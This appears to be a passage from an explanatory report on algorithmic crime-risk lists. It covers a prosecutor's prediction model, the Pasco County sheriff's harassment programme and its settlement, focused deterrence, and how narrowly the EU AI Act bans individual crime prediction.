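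The model used the office's records of more than 1.5 million people from 1995 to 2017. The researchers judged it by the 150 people with the highest predicted risk, about as many as the staff could handle. Between 70% and 80% of them returned, so 30 to 45 were false alarms.

These false alarms would do very little harm, because staff would use a plan only if the person came back with a new case. Otherwise the plan would go unused, and the office would have wasted some hours of work. A missed case would go through the courts as usual, without a plan.

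Arrests depend partly on where police look, but this common weakness in crime data also matters less because of the model's purpose. The office wanted to know who would be back in the system, and an arrest or a new case is the right measure of that. Unequal policing could still affect who gets one of the 150 places.

Rodolfa and colleagues assumed that the plans would help people and said that the office should regularly test whether they did. They also warned that the same predictions could do harm if the wrong agency used them. A prosecutor could use the same 150 names to seek longer sentences for repeat offenders.

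### Harassment in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a risk list far more punitively. It used a crude algorithm to label people "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that deputies looked for reasons to fine the families, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. One deputy wrote in an email that the aim was to make people leave the area or end up in prison. A colleague listed his main achievement of the year as helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses.

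Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented the residents, so he had a side in the dispute. But the emails and performance reviews came from the sheriff's own staff. The Institute for Justice (2021) also reports that a former deputy described orders to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

Four residents sued in 2021. Only one had been on the list, and the other three were parents of listed children (Institute for Justice, 2025). A count of false alarms would miss these parents, even though a home visit burdens everyone who lives there.

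The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. His office agreed that the visits had violated the residents' constitutional rights to freedom from unreasonable searches, to family association and to due process, and promised never to resume the programme. The residents received $105,000 from a sheriffs' association insurance fund, according to the television station WFLA. But the office told Reason (2024) that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe".

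Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who ran the patrol trial in Pittsburgh, advise cities to predict "where, not who". Officers who are given a forecast about a person may form an opinion of him before they meet, and he may never have committed a crime. This is a strong argument against giving police a list like Pasco's. It applies less to READI, because an outreach worker acting on a mistaken forecast was still only offering a job.

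### Focused deterrence

Focused deterrence, the strategy that Baltimore expanded, deliberately combines warnings with help. Police and community workers, often joined by prosecutors, social workers and victims' relatives, meet the people or groups behind most of a city's shootings. The threat of enforcement sometimes covers a person's whole group, and the help may include work, housing or addiction treatment.

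R Street describes a review of two dozen evaluations in which most of these programmes clearly reduced violence. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Chicago's list, but most of the evaluations compared places without assigning them at random. Saunders and colleagues point out that the evaluations usually measured violence in a city or neighbourhood and did not follow the people who received the warnings. They also can't easily separate the effect of the help from that of the threat.

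Focused deterrence usually relies on what police and community members know about current disputes, rather than on an algorithm. The people singled out are also told why and what they can do about it, whereas a Chicagoan with a high score might never find out about it. But if police warn a whole group and then respond to a shooting by arresting its members for minor offences, they can punish someone who had no part in the shooting. People are also left with only the threat if the promised job or flat never appears.

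### The European Union's ban

Chicago and Pasco County ended their lists without any general law against them. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has, since 2 February 2025, prohibited the sale or use of an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if it does so "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated processing of personal data, such as their address, debts or family.

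The word "solely" makes the ban narrow, and it leaves out several kinds of forecast:

- Forecasts of where crime will occur are generally outside it, unless police turn them into risk scores for individuals.
- Forecasts of who will become a victim are outside it. When police use them, the Act classes them as high-risk, a category that is legal but carries duties such as human oversight.
- Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.
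- Predictions of offending that rest on more than profiling or personality traits are also legal but high-risk.
- The Act does not cover lists that people draw up without AI, or systems used only for national security.

Chicago's first list would probably have fallen outside the ban, because it predicted who would be killed. The later scores also predicted who would shoot someone, so a European court would have to decide whether a score built on age, arrests and victimization is based solely on profiling. A spreadsheet like Pasco's might not count as AI if staff wrote its scoring rules by hand.

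The ban also depends on what a system predicts, whatever the city does with the prediction. READI's algorithm predicted who would be arrested for gun crime as well as who would be a victim of it, so a European city that copied it could face the same legal question as a police force, even if it used the names only to offer people work. The city could reduce the legal risk by predicting only who will be shot, or by having outreach workers choose who is offered work.
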